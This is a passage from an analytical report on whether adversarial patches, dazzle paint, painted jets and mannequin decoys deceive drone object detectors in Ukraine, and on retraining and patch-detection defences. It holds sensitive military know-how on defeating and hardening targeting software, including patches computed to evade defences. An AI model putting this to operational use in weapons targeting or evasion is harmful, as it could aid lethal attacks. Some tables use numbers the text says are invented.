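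Nobody has made this comparison outdoors with full-size cars. Du and colleagues printed only computed patterns, so part of the reduction they measured may come from simply having coloured paper on the roof. Their digital controls give a rough idea of how much. Random patterns cut objectness by 29% on roofs in the street, by 22% with strips in the street and by 51% on roofs in the car park. The printed strips cut the white car's score by 25%, and the printed roof patches in the car park cut the grey and white cars' scores by 49% and 25%. These three reductions are no larger, or hardly larger, than those from random patterns in the digital tests. The other eight, of 57 to 80%, are well above that level and are the evidence that a computed pattern can still work when printed.

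### Why a sheet worked and strips did not

The background sheets hid nearly all the model aircraft from YOLOv3, but the strips around real cars had a much weaker effect on a detector of the same type. No experiment has tried both designs on the same target, so any explanation of the difference is partly inference.

One likely reason is the area the pattern covers. The three strips have less than a quarter of the area of a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. A square sheet as long as that car would leave about 12 square metres of pattern visible around it, six times the area of the strips. The target's shape also matters. A car seen from above almost fills its box, so a pattern around it lies outside the box. An aircraft leaves much of its box empty between the wings and the tail. A sheet under the aircraft fills those gaps, where it probably influences the detector more than it would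 further out.

But coverage can't explain why the strips beat the roof patch in the digital tests, where their relative size was the same. Something about the real street must have weakened them. Woo and Lee suggest changes of viewpoint, partial obstruction and small placement errors. They did not test these explanations, but simple geometry supports them.

Consider the viewpoint. A car hides some of the ground behind it from any camera that is not directly overhead:

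hidden ground = height of the car × tangent of the camera's angle from the vertical

When a car 1.5 metres high with upright sides is viewed from 8 degrees off vertical, it hides 21 centimetres of ground on its far side, enough to cover the full width of a strip touching the car there. A balcony camera views the street at an angle, so it may well have missed part of the pattern. This could not happen in the digital test, because the program pasted all the strips on top of the picture. A roof patch stays in view at such angles, and a large sheet loses only a small part of its area.

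Narrow strips are also sensitive to alignment. If a driver stops 10 centimetres to one side, a side strip is off by half its width, whereas a roof patch that lies 10 centimetres off still covers at least 88% of the intended area. Du and colleagues allowed for random changes of size and angle in their computation, but they list no sideways shifts. Alignment matters less for a sheet that extends well beyond the aircraft, since the aircraft still has pattern on every side when it stops slightly off centre.

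Scale makes both problems worse. In the detector's overhead training images, one pixel covers 15 centimetres. A strip is therefore just over one pixel wide, so most pixels that contain part of it also contain road or car. The roof patch would measure about 8 by 6 pixels, which leaves little room for an elaborate design, but fine detail may not be essential. When Lian and colleagues compared digital patches 50 and 150 elements wide, each version did better on five of the ten detectors. A sheet 20 metres wide would span 133 pixels and keep far more of its pattern. The tests that used photographs of model aircraft did not cover wind, dirt or creases, all of which would affect a sheet of that size.

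The two placements differ most when the target moves. A roof patch travels with the car, and driving weakened its effect only slightly in the street test, where moving cars kept 29 and 34% of their score and parked cars kept 20 to 29%. Strips and sheets work only while the target is parked on or between them. Du and colleagues consider the strips more convenient because nobody has to alter the car, while Yeghiazaryan and colleagues consider the roof patch more practical because the strips limit where a car can go. The better choice depends on the target. An aircraft returns to a known stand and may remain there for days, so a pattern on the ground could protect it for much of the time. A vehicle that changes position every few hours would need a new pattern at each stop and would have none while driving between them.

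## Have machines been deceived in Ukraine, or only people?

In patch experiments, only a detector processes the pictures, so we know the pattern deceived a machine. Footage from Ukraine is harder to interpret because a video of a drone hitting a decoy seldom shows whether a person or a program chose the target. If a person chose it, we learn nothing about detectors from the strike. People reportedly steered the drone that hit the mock F-16 at Kanatove. The dummy Kozerog launcher was also a trick on people who watch drone video.

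No public report so far identifies a detector in this war that classified a decoy as a real target or missed a vehicle because of its paint. But such errors have become more likely because software now does more of the search for targets than it did in 2025.

### Following a target and finding one

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment by the US-based Institute for the Study of War, found that neither army was using AI-driven drones at scale. Most drones with "machine vision" only tracked targets, which is simpler than detecting them. An operator picked a target in the video, and the drone stored its image and steered towards it, even if the target moved or jamming cut the radio link. The program that does this, called a tracker, searches each new frame for whatever best matches the stored image, so it doesn't need to recognize the target as a truck.

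A decoy is unlikely to deceive a tracker directly. It must either deceive the operator who chooses the target or stand so close to a similar-looking real target that the tracker switches from one to the other. Unusual paint does not help much either, and a bold pattern might even make a truck easier to follow.

In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. This looks like a machine error, since the drone had already locked on, but nothing suggests that anyone had put the debris there as a decoy. The Institute for the Study of War adds that the footage shows Lancets hitting guns and rocket launchers but not attacking camouflaged targets. A Ukrainian manufacturer told an interviewer in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw", and that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognize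 targets 500 metres away.

Even then, Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 experimental drones a day, in groups of two to six, that found, classified and chose targets without an operator's approval. Ukraine was using a program called Avengers to detect targets in video from the front. The program passed these targets to strike units, so a decoy that deceived it would normally have to deceive a person too.

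### Who chooses the Hornet's targets

The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000, uses software to help find targets. Ukraine uses it against trucks on roads far behind the front. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, the operator reportedly selects an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives on it without further help. One person could supervise several drones this way. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human".

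An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps gave a fuller account in a June 2026 interview with TWZ, *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Units send Hornets and similar drones to a stretch of road in "hunting mode", with a list of priorities from intelligence. The software can recognize a type of target and attack it without human involvement. The officer said that a person "usually" makes the final decision and that the corps' policy requires it. "Usually" allows for exceptions, and we can't tell from the policy whether a person chose the target in any particular video.

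According to Ukraine's defence ministry, operators fly the drone to a target area, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026). These systems recognize military equipment, put a tracking marker on it and steer the final dive. But UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets. The two accounts are compatible if an operator confirms the marker before the dive.

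The ministry also says the software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. If so, a cold inflatable decoy should seldom fool it, and a heated one somewhat more often. The published account gives no error rate.

Russian statements add little. In July, Dmitry Kuzyakin, who runs a Russian drone design centre, said that the Hornet's makers had left the choice of target entirely to program code and that the drone might hit a bus full of children. Фещук (2026) reported this for Russian state media in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*. By October, Kuzyakin was playing the drone down, saying it had no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and recognition, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). A preset algorithm can choose a target, so the two statements don't quite contradict each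 other, but both are convenient for the Russian side.

### Drones without an operator

Better evidence that a machine chose a target comes from a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Ukrainian experts think the drone had no operator at the end of its flight, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. The drones in these attacks carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and this one's group of about six sent no radio signals. Each contained a small Nvidia computer of a type common in robots.

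Those computers were not encrypted. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, investigators could read the terrain pictures used for navigation and the code listing the classes of object to attack. People had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software was to pick a final target such as a propane tank.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and never reached a tank. That was a failure to avoid an obstacle, and none of the accounts mentions a decoy or camouflage. The attack is evidence that software now chooses some targets in this war, but not that anyone has deceived it.

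Ukraine may have done something similar earlier. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a test from about two years before. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, said that ten small drones with no video link flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, set to attack everything they detected. Later flights by other drones showed that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. The public evidence for this test is Kokhanovskyy's account.

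Meduza reported in August 2026 that armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen. In Crimea, Ukraine was still testing drones that choose their own targets. A person therefore probably chose the target in most strikes on decoys, especially the earlier ones.

### Tyres on bomber wings

Around August 2023, Russian crews began covering bombers and strike aircraft with old tyres. This was the first well-known measure that outsiders linked to machine vision. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) includes a satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 that shows tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base.

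Newdick's publication, TWZ, suggested that the tyres were there to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera images with a stored picture of the target. Detectors work differently, but both depend on an aircraft looking roughly as expected, and a layer of tyres changes its colour, texture and outline.

In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, said in a discussion of AI and data that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings. She was describing the tyres' effect and could not speak for the Russian crews, although Newdick treats her remark as confirmation of what the tyres were for. She named no model and gave no figures, but she called the tyres a "classic unclassified example", so she may have known of tests she could not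 discuss.

Moore's claim is plausible, since a patch of random colours on part of an aircraft roughly halved a detector's average precision in a digital test by Adhikari and colleagues. Like the random patch, tyres need no computation, and they can cover much more of the wing. They change the aircraft's appearance but not its background. No attack is publicly known to have failed because of them. A missile that missed a tyre-covered bomber might have missed because of jamming or poor navigation instead.

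### Aircraft painted on concrete

Painted aircraft exploit context. Satellite images showed the outlines of fighter jets painted on Russian airfields, according to Business Insider's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* (2024). Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at Britain's Royal United Services Institute, thought they were likely false targets for Ukrainian attack drones with simple cameras that recognize the shape of an aircraft. Russia has also painted submarines at its bases, RFE/RL reports.

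A painted jet has the outline of a real one, but no height, no engine heat and no shadow that moves with the sun. To pass as real, it depends heavily on being painted where jets park. People who studied the satellite images recognized the paint, but a drone with a low-resolution camera pointed almost straight down might mistake it for a jet. Bronk's explanation therefore makes sense, though he inferred the purpose from the pictures. The paint might also deceive a human operator with a poor video link.

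How well painted jets protect real ones would depend largely on how the drone chooses between several aircraft. If it attacks the shape its recognizer scores highest, a painted jet protects a real one only by scoring higher. If it attacks the first acceptable shape it finds, the number of painted jets matters more. With six real jets and three painted ones, all equally acceptable and met in random order, a third of such drones would attack a painted jet.

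There is no public record of a decoy deceiving a drone's image recognizer in Ukraine. Even a crater beside a painted decoy jet would be ambiguous, because the drone might have been aiming at a real aircraft nearby or flying to coordinates that an analyst had chosen from an old satellite image.

### Black-and-white trucks

At the end of May 2026, pictures of Russian military trucks with bold white markings began to circulate online. Newdick describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling leaf-like shapes, both of which extend over the wheels and tyres. A social media post in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) cites Russian military channels as saying that the stripes should make vehicles harder for AI-assisted drones to identify. The timing fits this suspected purpose, because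 Ukraine had just stepped up its attacks on supply roads with drones like the Hornet.

Striped trucks are usually compared to British warships painted with "dazzle" patterns in the First World War. The comparison is loose, because the stripes are supposed to keep a truck from being recognized, whereas dazzle paint made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge the course and speed of a ship they could still see.

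Two specialists told RFE/RL that this could work. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said the stripes "would certainly have an effect" if a detector's training pictures contained none like them. He also said that a detector for military buses should not flag school buses, which is one reason armies can't simply train detectors to accept any truck-like shape. A narrow definition protects civilians, but it also makes an oddly painted military vehicle easier to miss.

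Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed that the paint may work better than many people think, because it makes the trucks look unlike the images the software was trained on. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, since the software can be retrained, and he noted that a person can easily recognize the painted trucks.

Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that striped paint on trucks would not hinder his units in any way and that they would hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos". UNITED24 Media reports no comparison of striped and plain trucks to support this, and a commander has reason to sound confident. The Azov officer told TWZ that no Russian countermeasure was yet effective, but he was talking about nets and men with shotguns. Brave1 said only that both sides keep adapting.

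Kolesnyk and the two specialists are talking about different things. De Cubber and Humphreys are describing whether software recognizes a truck, whereas Kolesnyk is describing whether his regiment can destroy one, and his operators can see the truck for themselves. A simple calculation shows how both can be right:

share of trucks found = s + (1 − s) × h

Here s is the share of trucks that the software flags, and h is the share of unflagged trucks that the operator notices unaided. Suppose that the software flags 80% of plain trucks and only 40% of striped ones, and that people notice striped trucks more easily. The numbers in the table are invented.

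| Operator | Unflagged trucks noticed, plain / striped | Plain trucks found | Striped trucks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches one drone closely | 50% / 80% | 90% | 88% |
| Supervises several drones | 10% / 20% | 82% | 52% |
| None | 0% / 0% | 80% | 40% |

The stripes achieve almost nothing when each drone has its own attentive operator, even though they have halved the software's success. They become useful as each operator takes on more drones. Newdick similarly argues that the paint has value only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. He also warns that the paint may affect infrared cameras less, especially at longer wavelengths.

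The size of the effect on the software is unknown. In the closest experiment, by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, random patterns hid at most a fifth of the simulated vehicles. This suggests that paint has a modest effect when it isn't designed against a particular detector, though a detector trained mostly on dark green army trucks might do worse. In either case, the paint changes the look of the truck but leaves it on the road, a background that a detector would associate with trucks.

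Published strikes could in principle provide a rough test. NDTV reports that open-source analysts have located about 150 strikes on Russian vehicles between early May 2026 and the time of its report. If a tenth of the trucks on those roads had been striped throughout and the paint had no effect, about 15 of the strikes should have hit striped trucks, so a count of only five would suggest that the paint helps. But some of the strikes came before the paint appeared, and nobody has published the share of trucks that have it. Ukrainian units also choose which videos to release, and after Kolesnyk's remarks, footage of a burning striped truck would be particularly attractive to them. Even a reliable difference would reflect the combined performance of software and operators.

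### Mannequins beside the road

The newest measure is a return to decoys. In November 2026, footage showed mannequins in military gear at improvised positions along roads in occupied Ukraine. They imitate mobile fire teams, the small groups that Russia posts along its supply routes to shoot down drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) quotes analysts at Exilenova+, a Telegram channel that published the footage, who thought this was "likely" an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves. УНН, a Ukrainian news agency, states the same purpose as fact.

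The false positions exploit context by giving the figures a believable setting, which could also deceive people. DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) describes the figures as imitation air defences meant to deceive Ukrainian drones, but that description fits a drone with a human operator as well as one that recognizes targets itself.

The mannequins might work in at least two ways without deceiving any detector. Ukrainian operators had been attacking real fire teams since at least May, so a mannequin might draw a drone that would otherwise have hit a fuel tanker. A mannequin might also keep drones away from a road that has no real protection. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukraine's planning software chooses routes that avoid known air defences. If a false position got into the intelligence data, the software could route drones around it. The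 software would then be working correctly with false information that people had given it.

None of these reports describes a drone attacking a mannequin or changing course because of one. The publicity probably made the mannequins less effective against people, since any Ukrainian operator who had seen the footage would know to check more carefully, but it would not change how a drone's detector responded to them.

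### A decoy maker's hypothesis

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Édouard Maurin (2026) makes the most explicit argument that armies should now aim their deceptions at machines, but his opening example is a trick on people. On the night of 5 January 2025, he was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk where nobody knew which army held a certain trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed people coming out of a bunker to search the trench, and he concluded that the Russians held it.

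This is unusually good evidence of deception because the signal was known to be false, the quick reaction makes sense only if somebody believed it, and a camera recorded that reaction. Videos of struck decoys usually show only the decoy and an explosion.

Maurin argues that a deceiver should now target the whole chain of sensors, classification software and decisions, as well as the enemy commander. He admits that he has not seen this work and calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He discloses that he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so the admission goes against his commercial interest, which makes it more credible. It is also a reason to doubt news reports that take the effect for granted.

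His main evidence that decoys waste munitions is the unarmed drones that Russia mixes with armed ones. Each unarmed drone costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile can cost millions. But these drones deceive radar, so they don't show whether decoys can fool an image detector.

Maurin also suggests that a decoy can be useful even if the software rejects it, because it takes up the software's capacity or an analyst's attention. The point about attention is more convincing, since an analyst who has to check every box loses time. A detector like YOLO26 evaluates the same number of locations however many decoys are in the picture, so a few more add almost no computation.

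### Telling a machine's error from a person's

The most direct evidence would be the drone's logs. If they recorded the boxes the software drew, each box's class and score, and when the operator approved one, they would show whether the software had flagged a decoy as a target before anybody chose it. Armies have good reasons to keep such logs secret, because an opponent could use them to learn which decoys work.

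Without the log, the absence of a radio link is still evidence that software chose the target, as it was in Zaporizhzhia. If a drone that nobody could control dived at a painted aircraft, software made the final choice. But a person may have been deceived first, if an operator sent the drone to an abandoned airfield in the belief that it was in use.

It is hardest to tell whether the machine or the person was deceived when software makes a suggestion and a person accepts it. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, a human approval doesn't prove that the person independently mistook the decoy for a real target. An investigator with the original video could test the two judgements separately by rerunning the detector on it and showing it, without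 the detector's boxes, to operators who don't know the outcome.

| Detector flags the decoy | Operators accept it without boxes | Likely explanation of the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The software misled the operator |
| No | Yes | The operator made the mistake |
| Yes | Yes | Either could have made the mistake alone |
| No | No | Something else, such as false intelligence or a deliberate strike on a known decoy |

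Such a test needs the same version of the drone's software and operators under similar time pressure. Otherwise, people who can pause the footage in a quiet room would recognize decoys that would fool a tired crew.

Camouflage is harder to investigate than decoys because a drone that overlooks a striped truck flies on, and nobody publishes the video. An investigator would need recordings of striped and plain trucks on the same roads, from similar heights and in similar light, including all the trucks that the drones did not attack. An army can get a clearer answer by flying the drone over one of its own trucks before and after painting it. Ukraine may well have done this with the Hornet, but Brave1 would not discuss specifics.

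Outsiders could also investigate this by testing software from captured drones. If the unencrypted computers from Zaporizhzhia contain the trained network as well as the list of target classes, investigators could show the network pictures of real and imitation propane tanks, both in petrol stations and in empty fields. This would test whether the imitations fool software that an army has used, and whether the setting affects the result. None of the accounts of the wreckage mentions such a test.

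## How long does a deception last once the other side adapts?

An army can change its detector once it learns that the detector has been reporting plywood launchers as real or missing striped trucks. Todd Humphreys, one of the two specialists who thought striped paint might work, told RFE/RL that the software would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again". Trucks with a swirling pattern did appear soon after the first striped ones.

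The opposite view is that the cycle will stop. General-purpose vision models may have learned from such varied pictures that no paint scheme is new to them, or a second kind of sensor may reveal what the camera misses. Which view is right depends on how well the searching army's available responses work and what each one costs.

### Retraining on captured paint and decoys

The most direct response is to collect pictures of the new paint or decoy, label them correctly and continue training the detector on them. A striped truck gets the label "truck", and a decoy gets its own label or no bounding box.

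The best figures on whether this carries over to new designs come from computed patches that hide people. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch and used part of it to retrain three programs that find patches in a picture so that a detector can ignore them. The table gives the detector's average precision for people, in per cent, on two patch designs outside the collection.

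| Patch-finding program | Cloak design, before → after | T-shirt design, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Adyolo | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

Retraining on many designs improved detection of designs that were not in the training set, although Adyolo gained only 4 points in one case. This counts against the simplest version of Humphreys's cycle, in which every new pattern sends the searching army back to the start. A tenth paint scheme may work less well than the first if the detector has already been trained on nine. But the training set has to be varied: Van Etten's patch finder was almost perfect on the ten patches it had trained on but rarely detected two black-and-white ones. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes the shortage of patch collections as a significant limit on such defences.

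How much a deceiver gains also depends on how often it changes its disguise and how quickly the other side adapts. Suppose a new paint scheme works for three weeks, until the other side has gathered pictures, retrained its software and updated its drones. If the deceiver repaints every twelve weeks, the paint works a quarter of the time. If it repaints every four weeks, the paint works three quarters of the time, but it has to repaint the whole fleet three times as often. Maurin expects decoys to have a similar "window of first exposure", which closes when a system has trained on confirmed fakes. He adds that neither the initial success nor the later recognition is automatic.

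Retraining has side effects. A detector must accept a wider range of objects as trucks to recognize striped ones, which causes more false alarms, but a narrower range to reject decoys, which causes more misses. An opponent who uses both paint and decoys therefore creates conflicting requirements for retraining. Retraining for one task can also harm performance on another. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, gave eight families of detectors further training on civilian drone pictures. The detectors then did better on military footage from the air and worse on footage from the ground.

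Computed patterns are harder to train against because anyone with access to the retrained detector can compute a new pattern for it. The usual defense is to compute new patches throughout training. *IPG* (2025) calls this impractical for detectors, since an object and its patch can be almost anywhere in the picture. When Saha and colleagues tried it on YOLOv2, the most thorough version took almost six days, and the resulting detector performed worse than the ordinary one, both with and without a patch in the picture.

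### Training a detector to depend less on the surroundings

Saha and colleagues had more success with training that reduces the effect of context. Their main method adds a penalty to the training loss. For each box, the program calculates how strongly each part of an intermediate layer affects the score, then works out what share of that influence comes from inside the box:

share from inside = influence from inside the box ÷ influence from the whole image

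Training penalizes the network for relying on an object's surroundings. The network can still use them, but only where they reduce its errors enough to outweigh the penalty.

They also tried varying the backgrounds, by cutting objects out of one photograph and pasting them into another, and using a network with narrower receptive fields. They tested each version with a corner patch computed to fool that version, so the figures allow for a deceiver who knows about the change.

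| Training | mAP, no patch | mAP, computed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Penalty on outside influence | 76.1% | 64.8% |
| Objects pasted into other photographs | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Narrow receptive fields | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Training on computed patches (shorter version) | 70.5% | 50.5% |

The patch had no effect on the narrow network, but the detector with the penalty was more accurate even under attack. The penalty recovered about two fifths of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point.

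These averages combine very different results for different objects. Pasting objects into other photographs raised the average precision for aeroplanes under attack from 29.7% to 70.8%, and the detector found them in ordinary pictures about as well as before (79.9% against 79.3%). But precision on ordinary pictures fell from 49.7% to 34.7% for bottles and from 56.8% to 38.9% for potted plants. The aeroplane result comes from only 68 photographs, in which the aircraft are much larger than in a satellite image. Results for an aircraft that covers 20 pixels may be closer to those for bottles.

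Nobody seems to have tried the penalty against the printed sheets that hid model aircraft. It might help less there, because it discourages only influence from outside the bounding box, and part of a sheet under an aircraft lies inside the box.

A newer approach trains the network on pictures cropped to the object. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) tested this on artificial pictures in which each breed of dog had one kind of background during training and a different kind in the test. A network trained on whole pictures correctly identified the breed of 37.9% of the dogs, compared with 94.3% for one trained on crops. The 37.9% figure varied widely between training runs, but an older network also improved with cropping, from 80.9% to 96.4%.

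### Real targets lost along with the decoys

Reducing the effect of context can make a detector miss real vehicles, as the earlier example of the firing position shows. A vague shape there, with evidence of 20 to 1, had an 80% chance of being a vehicle. Suppose a detector no longer distinguishes a firing position from a field and applies prior odds of 1 to 100 everywhere. The vague shape's probability falls to 17%, so the detector rejects a crude decoy. A clearly visible vehicle in the field, with evidence of 200 to 1, rises from 17% to 67%, so the detector finds it. But a real launcher under a net in the firing position may also show only a vague shape, and the detector now rejects that too.

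The earlier formula for wasted strikes shows how this affects an attacker. The table again assumes three decoys per real target, and the numbers are invented.

| Detector | Decoys accepted | Real targets accepted | Strikes wasted | Real targets that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 60% | 80% | 69% | 20% |
| Retrained, no loss on real targets | 10% | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| Retrained, with a loss on real targets | 10% | 50% | 38% | 50% |

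The last detector still wastes far fewer strikes than the first, but it misses half of the real targets. Whether it is an improvement depends on how many munitions the attacker has. In the earlier case of 10 real launchers and 30 decoys, an attacker using the first detector hit 8 launchers with 26 munitions and 4 with 13. The last detector accepts only 5 launchers and 3 decoys, so the attacker hits 5 launchers with either number. Above about 16 munitions, the first detector hits more launchers, so an army with plenty of cheap drones might reasonably keep it even though decoys often fool it.

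As a compromise, Janouskova and colleagues run the recognizer on both the whole picture and the cropped object, multiply each answer's confidence by an objectness score, and keep the answer with the higher product. They tried this with SigLIP2, a recent general-purpose model trained on captioned pictures.

| Test pictures | Whole picture | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
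| Objects closely tied to their background | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |

Removing the background lowered accuracy by 5 points on ordinary photographs and by 17 on photographs where the object and background usually go together. Some of the 17-point drop came from cropping the wrong part of the picture. Using both the full picture and the crop recovered nearly all of that drop and also gave the best results on rare backgrounds. These tests involved naming an object in a photograph, not finding vehicles from the air. If a detector combined the two views by the same rule, a decoy in a convincing place would need to pass in only one of them.

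Context can also help expose a false object. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes a check that compares a detected object with its neighbours and raises an alarm when they don't fit together. The check generally worked better in scenes with more objects. It might catch a decoy howitzer standing alone in a meadow, but one surrounded by tracks, nets and ammunition boxes has the neighbours expected of a real howitzer.

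### Finding a patch and blacking it out

Computed patches tend to be conspicuous, so a program can look for them before the detector runs. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two clues that don't require examples of earlier patches. A patch usually has little to do with its surroundings, so the program measures how much information each small window of the picture shares with its neighbors. A patch may also differ in image quality from the rest of the picture, so the program recompresses the picture at several settings and notes which areas change differently. It combines the results into one map and marks the most suspicious fifth of the pixels. A separate program divides the picture into regions, and PAD blacks out any region where at least half the pixels are marked.

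In a digital test on pictures of people, one printable patch reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 96.4% to 44.1%, and the PAD defense raised it to 85.8%. On pictures without a patch, PAD lowered mAP by only 0.3 points. PAD was much weaker against some natural-looking patches, and in the worst case it raised YOLOv5s's mAP only from 36.0% to 42.0%.

The image-quality clue works best on patches pasted into an image file. When a camera photographs a printed patch together with the scene, both go through the same lens and compression, and Jing and colleagues found that the other clue then mattered more. PAD still cut the attack's success rate to 2.3% on a public collection of photographs of printed patches.

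Zheng and colleagues compared PAD with other defences on 11 detectors. Without a defence against the patches, the detectors' average precision for people had a mean of 30.7%. PAD raised it to 76.1%, and another defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5%. But PAD took about 30 seconds per picture, in which time a drone filming 25 frames a second would record 750 more. NutNet took less than a tenth of a second. In a test with printed patches at up to 9 metres, several other defences did better than PAD, because PAD often mistook people for patches and blacked them out.

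That error would be serious in a search for vehicles. A truck with bold stripes on a plain road has some of the features that PAD looks for, and if PAD blacked it out, the recognizer would miss the truck. Blacking out a sheet under an aircraft could also leave the aircraft on a black square, which is still an odd background. There is little evidence on how well defences work against patterned surroundings. In Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues' simulated street, a patch defence undid only a small part of the computed texture's effect.

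A deceiver can also compute a patch that avoids the defence. Saha and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a picture contained a patch, and it was right about 98.3% of the attacked pictures. When they included this network in the calculation that produces the patch, its accuracy fell to 5.5%, and the new patches harmed the object detector almost as much as the old ones. Blurring the picture raised mAP from 56.2% to 71.5%, but patches computed to account for the blur lowered it to 53.3%. Zheng and colleagues found that such adaptation easily defeated SAC, while PAD remained relatively effective, partly because its region-finding program is large and difficult to compute patches against.

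### More frames and more sensors

A drone takes many pictures of the same place, and a deception has to work in all of them. If a pattern hides a truck in 80% of frames and each frame is an independent trial, the chance that it hides the truck in all ten of ten frames is 11% (0.8¹⁰). But reporting anything that appears in a single frame also increases false alarms. A false alarm rate of 1% per frame becomes almost 10% over ten frames.

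A patch that works in one video frame generally works in the next, so a drone gains more by changing its height or direction than by taking more frames from the same position. The roof patch that Shrestha and colleagues simulated worked much less well from higher up and failed at steep angles. Changing cameras may also help. According to research that Woo and Lee summarize, differences between cameras can strongly affect how stable a printed attack is. They also cite patches designed to stop a program from matching an object in one frame to the same object in the next, so programs that track objects through video can be attacked too.

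Pictures taken hours or days apart are more useful for exposing decoys than pictures taken seconds apart. A painted jet never moves and its shadow never turns, so comparing a morning picture with an afternoon one would reveal it. However, a real launcher may leave before the second picture is taken.

Thermal cameras and radar measure things that paint barely changes. When van Lier and colleagues applied patterns computed for one kind of image to another kind, the patterns lost much of their effect. Decoy makers have responded with heaters and reflectors, so adding a second sensor makes decoys more expensive but not impossible.

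How the software combines the sensors matters as much as having them. Suppose a thermal camera accepts 30% of decoys and 70% of real targets, independently of the daylight camera, and there are again three decoys per real target.

| Rule | Decoys accepted | Real targets accepted | Strikes wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera alone | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| Both cameras must accept | 18% | 56% | 49% |
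| Either camera may accept | 72% | 94% | 70% |

Requiring both cameras to agree saves munitions but raises the share of real targets that escape from 20% to 44%. Accepting either camera's answer finds nearly all the real targets but doesn't reduce the number of munitions wasted. A program that combined the two cameras' scores could do better than either rule, but training it would require pictures of the same targets from both cameras.

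Cheap drones often can't carry both a day and a night sensor. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, reports that Ukrainian teams choose one or the other for each mission. An army could still compare pictures from different drones if the target stays put until the second one arrives.

### What a human reviewer can catch

Kostiuk and colleagues also found that people in Ukraine generally kept control of lethal decisions. This human review works better against decoys than against camouflage. A reviewer who looks at a launcher the software has flagged may notice that it is plywood. But as Adhikari and colleagues point out, the software never forwards a target it hasn't detected, so nobody reviews the camouflaged targets it misses.

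The searching army can lower the threshold so that reviewers see more boxes. Suppose a day's video contains 100 trucks. At the normal threshold, the software flags 80 of them along with 200 other objects, and a person who spends 10 seconds on each box needs 47 minutes to check them all. At a lower threshold, it flags 95 trucks and 5,000 other objects, and checking them takes 14 hours, which is more than 13 extra hours of work to find 15 more trucks.

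Checking a random sample of pictures in which the software found nothing takes less work and can show that a new paint scheme is in use. If one such picture in 1,000 contains a hidden truck, a reviewer has to look at about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That is far too slow for finding individual trucks, but one find is enough to start collecting pictures for retraining.

### Do general-purpose models depend less on context?

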